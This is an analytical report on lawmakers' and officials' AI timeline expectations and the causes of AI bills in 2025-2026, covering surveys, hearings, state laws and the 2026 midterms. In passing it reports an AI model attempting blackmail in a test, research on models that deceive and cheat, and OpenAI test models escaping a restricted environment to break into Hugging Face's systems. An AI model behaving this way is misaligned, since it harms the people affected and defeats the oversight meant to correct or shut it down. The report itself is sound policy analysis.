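Lawmakers could act early on AI without pressure from voters if they, or the people who brief them, expect advanced AI soon. There is less evidence about these expectations than about the public's, because elected officials rarely answer surveys. The best figures on officials' timelines come mostly from people who advise on policy or carry it out. For members of Congress, researchers have had to rely on public statements.

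### National security practitioners

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 people with experience in fields such as defense, intelligence, diplomacy and technology policy. The survey, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran from April 30 to July 15, 2026. They asked when "AGI-like" systems, meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, would emerge. The median best guess was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected such systems by 2035. The median for AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains was 2038, although twenty respondents thought AI would never progress from AGI-like systems to that level. If the 2038 median excludes those twenty, including them would make it later.

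The practitioners' date of 2032 falls between the public's and the experts'. Half of Americans polled in autumn 2025 expected expert-level AI by about 2027. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for HLMI, and LEAP's median expert in spring 2026 gave 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The three groups were forecasting somewhat different events. The practitioners' definition covers knowledge and intelligence but not physical work, so it is easier to meet than HLMI.

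The form of the question may also have made the practitioners' date earlier. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of advanced AI arriving, the format that drew the earlier dates from AI researchers in 2023. Some practitioners struggled with this format. Seventeen of the 111 gave years in an impossible order, such as a later year for the 10% chance than for the 50% chance, and another two gave all three in reverse.

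Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their dates are close to those of professional forecasters, citing a model from the AI Futures Project and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. But the Metaculus question is about the first "weakly general" AI system, an easier milestone than human-level intelligence in all domains, so a similar date there does not really show agreement.

The sample probably expects AGI sooner than officials in general do. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked respondents to suggest others. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who consider AI an important issue may be overrepresented. Respondents also described colleagues as far behind them, and one wrote that the national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI".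 If that is right, a random sample of officials would have given later dates, or none.

The survey opened soon after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that it closed just before the news that an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems. The early dates that respondents forecast therefore can't be a reaction to that incident, though they may partly reflect excitement about Mythos.

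Few of these people were lawmakers. About 97 had served in the US government, and only about 16 of those (17%) had experience in Congress, as members, staff or employees of its support agencies. The survey is better evidence about the officials lawmakers hear from than about lawmakers themselves.

The practitioners expected AGI soon and were also worried. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, with the middle half of answers between 15% and 75%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people by 2050, and how much of that risk society should accept. Of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, 61% put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. But the analysis is descriptive and doesn't test whether those who expected AGI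 earliest were the most worried.

Some respondents saw no need for a date. "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy," one wrote, and another argued that work on national security capabilities could go ahead regardless of views on AGI. Others complained that the government has too little technical expertise and depends on what companies tell it. If so, some officials may have taken their dates from the same chief executives the public hears.

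### What members of Congress say

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to collect the public statements every member of Congress has made about AI. The post's author used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model with web search, to find the statements. A second model, GPT-4o, scored them on how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. The author compared the scores with a measure of each member's ideology.

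Roughly 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously. The post names 21 (ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent senator Bernie Sanders), or about 4% of the 535 seats. The parties were not obviously split on this, though most of the members who worried most about a threat to humanity were Democrats. Claude found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members.

The count could be too high or too low because language models gathered and scored the quotes. The author calls the scores noisy, and found at least one minor mistake in the quotes that Claude had gathered. When a view is rare, even a small error rate can distort a list of the people who hold it. Claude found statements from about 363 members who are not on the list. If GPT-4o wrongly rated 2% of such members as taking AGI seriously, that would add about seven false names, a third as many as the whole list. The author checked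 every quote in the post, which should have caught some of these errors but would not have caught members whose statements the search missed.

Public statements are also an imperfect guide to what politicians believe. A member may say nothing about AI because it is outside her committee's work, even if she has thought about it for years. A commenter who works in policy warned that politicians can say they are concerned about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. The scores don't measure when politicians expect AGI, and someone who takes it seriously might expect it in 2028 or in 2045.

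The 21 members disagree about what to do. The post describes seven of them, six Republicans and the Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin, as concerned only or mostly with beating China. Many of the others worry about losing control of AI. Both groups may feel that time is short, but a member who wants to reach AGI before China may oppose a safety law that a member who fears AGI would support. So if lawmakers came to expect advanced AI as early as the public does, they could act sooner without regulating more.

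At least three of the members of Congress most concerned about AI safety have technical training, so their constituents aren't their only source of expectations. Bill Foster, a physicist, worked with neural networks in the 1990s. Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning. Beyer also doesn't simply defer to the industry. He has described being told that AGI is very far off, and said he didn't want to be "calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously".

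### A hearing and a forum

In June 2025, a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI at which several members discussed AGI openly. One witness, Mark Beall, told them that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and the other toward superintelligence, and that nobody could win the second. He cited Nobel laureates and AI developers in support. In his opening statement, he gave no arrival date for advanced AI and cited no polling.

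His testimony seems to have made an impression. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an account of the hearing in the newsletter Transformer, quotes the Republican Dusty Johnson as saying it had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether a country that lost control of its systems could give rise to an independent AGI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, described a bill he was preparing on AGI safety. The insider account predicts this kind of influence, with an expert creating the sense of urgency and no mention of voters.

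The hearing is also a rough check on the LessWrong tally. Transformer reports remarks by seven members, and only three of them (Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Nathaniel Moran) are among the tally's 21. Johnson is not, though he said that anybody who felt no urgency was not paying attention. Perhaps his remarks were too general to count, since urgency about AI isn't necessarily urgency about AGI. But Tokuda was included on the basis of very limited public statements, so a few words can decide whether a member is listed.

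One alarming hearing is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole expects. The committee's subject was China, so its members were more likely than most to think about races and threats. Transformer noted that there had been a similar burst of concern in spring 2023, and that Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation when the hearing took place.

Some briefings take place outside hearings. On September 18, 2025, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a forum on AGI in the Capitol. The Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a discussion with policymakers about which warning signs to look for and which steps would be worth taking in any case. The Future of Life Institute also supported the survey of national security practitioners and commissioned the autumn 2025 poll of Americans. Lawmakers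 may therefore hear about both the public's and the specialists' expectations from the same advocacy group. Other organizations conducted the poll and the survey, so the group's involvement doesn't make the figures wrong, but the two are not independent evidence when they agree.

### Stories and expert information

A field experiment in late 2021 tested what gets legislators interested in AI. Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators, nearly all of those in office. They randomly assigned emails that told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, gave only basic background on the think tank. Each kind had two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about social and ethical effects. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly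 arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match.

Schiff and Schiff counted a legislator as engaged if the office clicked on the material, or registered for or attended a webinar that December. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, according to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. These are relative increases, so the difference between them may be tiny. Suppose that 10% of offices engaged after the control email. Then 12.8% engaged after the expert information and 13.4% after the story, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. With about 2,430 offices receiving each kind of email, the standard error of that gap is

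$$\sqrt{\frac{0.128 \times 0.872 + 0.134 \times 0.866}{2430}} \approx 0.0097,$$

or about one percentage point. The data are consistent with stories and expert information working equally well, which is how Schiff and Schiff read them.

The ethical and economic versions also did equally well within each party. Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more overall. So did those in states that had not yet legislated on AI, perhaps because the subject was newer to them.

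An account of what happened to one man drew as much interest as a fact sheet, which is some evidence against the idea that lawmakers listen only to experts on technical subjects. But the think tank chose the story and sent it, so the experiment doesn't show that legislators respond to what ordinary people expect. Neither facial recognition nor competition with China is a forecast about AGI. The interest measured also may not lead to legislation, since an aide may have done the clicking, and a legislator who attends a webinar may later vote against every AI bill or never see one.

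### State and local officials

Schiff and Schiff followed the emails with a survey on whom legislators think they should listen to. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, collected in late 2021 and early 2022. Only about 2% of those invited took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than most. Even so, the answers show what these offices thought before ChatGPT and the current wave of forecasts.

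In the survey, 65% of legislators chose to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait until people knew more, with no significant difference between the parties. They differed on how to regulate, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal regulation. Most Republicans wanted the government to monitor and encourage good practice instead. The survey included no question about when advanced AI would arrive, so these legislators' sense of urgency may have had nothing to do with AGI.

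Legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it was for policymakers to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, and also ranked members of the public higher. Democrats ranked academics, the federal government and international bodies higher. Academics and think tanks came closest to being a priority for both parties, ranking second on average among Democrats and third among Republicans. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked them second.

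These rankings give some support to both sides of the argument over public timelines. Experts rank high in both parties, which favors the insider account. But the party that gave more weight to the public also gave more weight to companies, whose leaders have offered some of the earliest dates. (The rankings record whom legislators think policymakers ought to hear, which may be a more respectable list than the one they actually hear.)

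Witness lists are better evidence of that. Jacobson and colleagues studied four AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, the head of a trade group for bail insurers helped draft a law on algorithms that assess defendants before trial, because the algorithms threatened his members' business. When Colorado considered limits on AI in insurance pricing, insurers and chambers of commerce testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. No academics testified, and the law passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a Colorado bill on facial recognition, which won some Republican votes. In these cases, lawmakers heard mostly from organized groups and specialists, who argued about harms that AI was already causing or soon might cause.

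Officials closer to voters have changed their minds more visibly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports two surveys, with the same questions, of elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 (524 people) and spring 2023 (504), before and after ChatGPT's release.

| Local officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall effect of AI up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
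| Overall effect of AI up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who say so | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who say so | 75% | 84% |

An 18-point rise in support for regulation is about six times the standard error for samples of this size, so chance can't explain it. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, though the researchers caution that other events in the same year may have contributed. The public also became more worried over this period, so officials may have been responding to voters, or both may have been responding to the same product and news coverage.

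The survey asked officials what AI would do between 2025 and 2050, so the rise doesn't show that they came to expect advanced AI sooner. More officials expected AI to reduce local jobs (48%) than to increase them (17%), and 83% expected more surveillance. An official who thinks HLMI will arrive in 2028 could give the same answers as one who thinks it will arrive in 2049.

Despite alarm about the long run, only 30% of the lawmakers surveyed thought they were likely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, while 57% thought it unlikely. At the time, 52% felt too poorly informed to make such decisions. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but wanted different policies. Members of Congress who take AGI seriously likewise disagree about what the law should be.

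### Lay and expert forecasts before the same lawmakers

No published study appears to have shown lawmakers public and expert forecasts and compared what they did next. A few studies come close by comparing other kinds of information or by tracking public and official attention over time.

The study closest in design is a Danish experiment by Senninger and Seeberg, *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* They emailed more than 6,000 political candidates an invitation to read a report on a problem in society, and randomly varied whether the report featured public concern about the problem, attention from rival parties, news stories or statistics. Statistics and public opinion drew the most interest, according to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*. This counts somewhat against a strict version of the insider account, in which politicians care little what voters think about a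 technical problem. But the experiment wasn't about AI, candidates may pay more attention to voters than sitting members do, and opening a report takes little effort.

Briefings can influence more than what legislators click on. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described briefing about 75 legislators in a Southern state on bills before them. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator, so that he could compare the same person's behavior on bills with and without a briefing. The briefings made legislators more likely to cosponsor a bill, which is a public commitment, though a weaker one than a vote. This shows that expert information can influence legislators, but it doesn't show that public opinion would have influenced them less.

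Evidence on AI itself comes from researchers who tracked how the American public and federal policymakers talked about the subject. They used a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each group's attention from its own past attention and the other group's. If $y_t$ is policymakers' attention in period $t$ and $x_t$ is the public's, then

$$y_t = a + \sum_k b_k\, y_{t-k} + \sum_k c_k\, x_{t-k} + e_t,$$

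where $e_t$ is whatever the model can't predict. The public leads if its past attention improves the prediction, which means that the $c_k$ are not all zero. The researchers found that the public did lead policymakers' attention to AI in general. It did not lead them on ethics in particular, and its influence showed up only when people were discussing AI's economic effects. Leading in this sense is about the order of events. If the public reacts to a new product within days and policymakers take weeks, the public will seem to lead even if each group is reacting to the product and ignoring the other.

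This indirect evidence suggests that lawmakers notice public concern, at least about jobs, and that experts can affect what they do about a particular bill. It doesn't show whether lawmakers would rely on the public's date or the experts' if the two conflicted. They may not have to choose, because they can use polls and expert forecasts for different purposes. A poll in which half the public expects expert-level AI by 2027 is weak evidence about when it will arrive, but good evidence about what constituents may be anxious about before the next election. A legislator could accept the experts' forecast of 2050 and still introduce a bill this year because of the poll.

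## What moved AI bills in 2025 and 2026

Sponsors of AI bills usually give their reasons in a press release, a letter or the opening lines of the bill. In 2025 and 2026 they cited hacking incidents, warnings from people inside AI companies, lost jobs and harm to children. Many said that AI was moving fast, but hardly any named a year when they expected advanced AI to arrive. No sponsor of a prominent bill seems to have cited a poll of when the public expects it.

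### Two bills about AGI

S. 2604, a Senate bill to set up an AGI steering committee at the Pentagon, has unusually tight deadlines. According to CongressDocket's summary, the Secretary of Defense would have to establish the committee by April 1, 2026. Its members, including the vice chiefs of the military services, would analyze how AI is developing toward AGI, assess adversaries' progress, and draft strategies for adopting AGI and countering hostile uses of it. They would report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and the committee would close at the end of 2027.

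These dates are weak evidence of when the sponsors expected AGI. A senator who expected it by 2028 would want a report within ten months, but would be unlikely to want the committee to close just as AGI arrived. One who expected it in 2040 might also want an early study and see no need for a permanent body. Congress sets short deadlines even for studies that have nothing to do with forecasts.

The other bill is the AGI Safety Act, which Raja Krishnamoorthi announced at the June 2025 hearing on AI and China. Transformer quotes him saying it would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with laws that apply to humans. Zvi recounts in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Krishnamoorthi opened with a clip from *The Matrix*, and Nimitz Tech reports that he also cited safety fears inside OpenAI. Neither gives a date for AGI's arrival. He had not introduced the bill when he announced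 it, and does not appear to have done so since.

Other members at the hearing asked about laboratory results. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, raised a test in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, later gave a similar reason for a bill of his own. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from his office, cites published research on models that deceive and cheat in pursuit of a goal. This evidence concerns what AI can already do, so lawmakers can act on it without a view on whether advanced AI will arrive in 2028 or 2050.

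### The ten-year moratorium

In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's spending and tax bill. Hendrix (2025) reports in *Transcript* that Republicans emphasized staying ahead of China at a subcommittee hearing on May 21, the day before the House passed the bill. By the time the bill reached its final Senate vote, the moratorium would have denied $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure to any state that passed a law regulating AI. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

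Short timelines could have mattered a great deal to the vote on a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium would have lasted until 2035, three years after national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 expected AGI-like systems. Legislators who shared that forecast were voting on whether states could respond when those systems arrived. But opponents had other reasons too. They included state attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Governors have an interest in keeping their own powers.

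In an April poll by Eichen and colleagues, 58% of Americans wanted strict government regulation of AI, including majorities in both parties. The House passed the moratorium a month later. Public opinion probably changed little between May and July, so it can't by itself explain why the two chambers acted differently. Eichen and colleagues leave lawmakers' motives open, writing that lawmakers and the public were aligned "whatever motivated lawmakers".

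The lopsided vote also makes the cause harder to find. If the Senate had split 60 to 40, researchers could have checked whether senators from more worried states, or senators who had said they took AGI seriously, were more likely to vote for removal. Only one senator voted against removal, which is too few for that comparison. Some of the 99 may have joined once they saw which way the vote was going.

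### Incidents, and bills that were ready for them

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model and limited access to it because of its hacking abilities. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after the announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had been dismissing security risks from AI.

Members of a House oversight subcommittee discussed the model at a roundtable on April 16. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be engineering its own destruction. Dave Min, a California Democrat, thought people in their districts would start to feel AI's impact "very soon". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, feared that Congress would fail to act and that in ten years the house would be "on fire". These remarks are about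 the closest that lawmakers' public reasons come to a timeline, and they forecast harm rather than AGI.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its test models had escaped a restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI datasets. Two days later, Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. A typical headline, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, correctly gives the order in which the public learned of the two events, but it encourages readers to assume that one caused the other.

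Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the posted text of Lieu and Moran's bill is dated July 13, before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. OpenAI's announcement followed on July 21, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The breach therefore can't have given Lieu and Moran the idea unless they had heard about it privately, but it may have affected when they introduced the bill and how much attention it got.

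Lieu also gave different explanations at different times. On July 15, between the date on the draft and the bill's introduction, he told an interviewer that AI had sped up much more than he had thought possible, and that Americans were fed up with inaction in Congress (*Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). Eight days later he cited the hack and, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, recent White House clampdowns on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All of these reasons may have been sincere, but sponsors tend to give the one that is in the news, so the reason in a press release may not be the one that led to the bill.

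Calls for incident reporting followed the same pattern, which Kingdon's account of policy windows predicts. After the breach, lawmakers pressed for rules requiring companies to report safety incidents, but a House Republican had already introduced such a bill by June 25, as PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) shows.

Sequence would be weak evidence even without the dated draft, because legislators now introduce AI bills all the time. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, gives a count of 1,136 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2025, or about 3.1 a day. If bills arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ a day, the chance that at least one appears within $d$ days of any event is

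$$1 - e^{-\lambda d}.$$

The chance that at least one new AI bill is introduced on a given day is about 96%. The chance is lower in autumn because most legislatures meet in the first half of the year, but for much of the year an incident on almost any date would be followed almost immediately by a new AI bill.

Incidents are more likely to have caused actions that would make no sense without them. On August 10, nineteen House Democrats wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson asking for immediate hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They began with the hacks by test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and argued that Congress had to act before a similar failure led to a much larger catastrophe. They would have been very unlikely to send that letter in June. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, also sent OpenAI questions about the breach for a planned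 Senate investigation.

The Democrats also cited jobs. They wrote that AI chief executives had predicted unemployment on a scale not seen since the Great Depression, and that companies had begun to lay off workers. A forecast did reach Congress in this case, but it came from the industry and concerned unemployment. The Democrats gave no arrival date for advanced AI and mentioned no poll.

### Warnings from inside the industry

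Some sponsors cite an expert warning as the reason for their bill. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, sponsored the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would help a federal standards agency track how much AI contributes to building the next generation of AI. Whitesides's office says the bill responds directly to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. This is a better example of a warning influencing a bill than the Kill Switch Act, because the sponsors name a particular document and the bill addresses the same subject.

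An individual can have a similar effect. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating a safety bill in September. People with knowledge of the talks said the main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. In the same week, OpenAI emailed congressional offices to ask for a safety law.

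Bernie Sanders has relied most openly on experts. He and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes a safety law. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, their bill begins with warnings from AI chief executives and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with two open letters calling for a pause or a ban.

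In September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar went further and proposed to ban superintelligence (Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). A ban on something that doesn't exist yet depends on forecasts more than most bills do, since a senator who expected superintelligence in 2090 would see no urgency. Yet Casar argued from past progress, saying that in four years AI had gone from the first ChatGPT to models that nobody could properly control. People can accept that argument without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive, which may be why politicians prefer it. It also fits the public's general sense that AI is moving fast, though lawmakers and voters may both have got that sense from the news.

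### State laws

States have passed many more AI laws than Congress has. Hayden analyzed 276 state laws enacted between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 82 deal with deepfakes, and only 33, in 12 states, regulate companies that develop or deploy AI. Ten laws regulate chatbots, and Hayden links the push for them to lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. Most state legislation therefore concerns harms that have already happened, and legislators would have had reason to pass it even if everyone had expected AGI in 2100.

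The laws where timelines could matter are those on frontier models, the most capable systems. California's SB 53 (2025) requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It drew on a report from experts Governor Gavin Newsom assembled after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The industry campaigned to defeat it. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, argued that it would counter the incentive to release dangerous models, as Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve* reports. That argument is about competition between companies, which would be a problem on any timeline.

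In 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which gives a state agency until January 2028 to designate independent organizations to assess new frontier models. A companion law, AB 1405, gives the state until January 2029 to set up a registry of AI auditors. In autumn 2025, half of Americans expected expert-level AI by late 2027, before either deadline. If California's legislators had shared that forecast and thought the assessments essential, they would presumably have asked for them sooner. The deadlines are early for someone who expects AGI in 2050, but they may only reflect the time an agency needs to write rules.

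Only statistical studies can go beyond single cases, and few exist. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues studied 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. They estimated how a state's chance of adopting an AI law in a given year depended on its economy, politics and population. In their main model, each additional percentage point of unemployment went with about 65% lower odds of adoption (the coefficient was −1.04, and $e^{-1.04} \approx 0.35$). Higher inflation also went with fewer laws. States under full Democratic control were more likely to adopt them, though that result was only marginally significant.

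Parinandi and colleagues suggest that voters see AI as a destroyer of jobs, and that lawmakers avoid the subject when jobs are scarce. If so, public influence would be delaying legislation. This is a guess about motives, since the study had no measure of what voters thought of AI. Its closest substitute was Trump's share of the vote, included partly as a possible sign of hostility to AI's growth. That share had no significant link with adoption, though states that voted more heavily for Trump introduced slightly fewer AI bills.

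The economic results are also fragile. The inflation figure is national, so every state has the same one in a given year, and anything else that changed from year to year could produce the same pattern. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when many legislatures cut their sessions short because of the pandemic. The model has 15 predictors and at most 27 adoptions, but statisticians often want ten events per predictor. The laws also include many that promote AI, such as Utah's program to link universities with businesses, and fear would not lead a state to pass those.

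The results on votes are firmer because they rest on about 3,000 individual decisions. Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for bills that protect consumers from AI (a predicted 84% versus 99.8%). On other AI bills, party made no clear difference.

No one appears to have tested whether states with more worried publics legislate sooner. The model would be a small extension of theirs:

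$$\log\frac{h_{st}}{1-h_{st}} = a_t + b\,W_{s,t-1} + c\,X_{st},$$

where $h_{st}$ is the chance that state $s$ passes its first law regulating AI companies in year $t$, $W_{s,t-1}$ is the share of its residents who were worried the year before, and $X_{st}$ covers the economy and party control. The term $a_t$ absorbs whatever affects all states in the same year, such as a famous incident. If $b$ is positive, worried states move earlier. Replacing $W$ with the share who expect advanced AI within five years would turn this into a test of timelines.

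The obstacle is a lack of data. A national poll of 1,000 people includes about 20 per state, so researchers would have to pool many polls or model state opinion from demographics. Only 12 states had passed laws regulating AI companies by the end of 2025, so the rule of thumb of ten events per predictor would allow roughly one predictor. Bills introduced or members' votes would provide far more data.

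### Why federal bills stalled

Congress has passed little AI regulation, even though the public wants it and lawmakers are alarmed. Lieu said in July 2026 that he could not name one law with any guardrails on AI from this Congress's House Republican leadership. One bipartisan attempt, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would bar developers from deploying advanced systems that fail to meet federal criteria. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it on September 29, 2025, citing the risk of losing control of AI and of adversaries weaponizing it. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows that the bill went to a Senate committee the same day and no further.

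Industry money is the usual explanation for stalled AI bills. Bores told Transformer that political influence was "pushing for nothing to happen" (*Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*), by which he clearly meant the donors behind Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that can spend without limit on elections. But the industry also failed to get what it most wanted, a federal override of state AI laws. Two attempts had failed in Congress by April 2026, according to Hayden. Lobbying evidently wasn't strong enough to pass the industry's own bill, but it may well have been strong enough to block others. Stopping a bill takes much less influence than passing one, because a bill has to clear committees, both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate.

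The industry is also divided. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million, but OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements in September 2026.

The strongest bipartisan effort ran into a dispute over state laws. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would require audits of large developers and stop states from regulating how companies develop models (Insurance Journal (2026)). States could still regulate how people use AI. The industry group NetChoice backed the effort but objected to the audits, according to ArcaMax. Lieu objected to the three-year limit on state laws because nobody knows what AI will look like in two or three years. His argument is about timing, but it depends on uncertainty and would lose its force if he were confident of any date.

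The sponsors' own voters seem to have disliked the draft too. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* cites surveys in which 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's opposed weakening their states' AI laws. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigned against the draft, released the surveys, so the wording may have favored that result. Obernolte and Trahan still introduced the draft's part on audits and transparency in July, perhaps because they thought few people would vote on the issue.

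### The midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centers helped the Democrats win.

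Polls seem to disagree sharply about how much AI influenced votes. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor (Gage (2026), *The AI Factions*). Both results can be right, because Buchanan's figure seems to come from a list on which AI competed with every other issue, while a voter can call any number of things a major factor. NBC's question also included data centers, which affect electricity bills and land. Someone who voted mainly on prices could have blamed data centers for higher electricity bills, and would then be counted in the 56% but not the 1%.

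The side opposing data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. These voters were deciding about buildings near them, so the results are poor evidence of what they expected from AGI.

Andrew Mamo, who advised candidates in Texas and Michigan, told the *Newsweek* panel described by Mills that voters were angry because the world seemed to be "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, rather than about any one thing AI was doing. If that is typical, the public's sense of the pace of AI did reach politicians through conversations on the campaign trail, but with no date attached. When Bill Foster backed a special House committee on AI in September, he similarly said that voters at home consistently named AI as one of their top issues.

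Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a strong law on frontier AI, with mandatory testing, within a few months. He reasons partly that members should be less afraid of industry money, because Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered on election night while groups that favor AI safety did well. Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $44.4 million of it from the groups that favor restrictions. A Senate with 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and President Trump would still have to sign the bill.

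If such a law passes, it will be hard to credit any one cause, because the majority, the balance of campaign money and the record of incidents will all have changed within six months. The investigations lawmakers have announced suggest their priorities. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) sorts the investigations under ten headings, including chips, data centers, surveillance, the White House's ties to industry, and AI companies and policy, but none for AGI.
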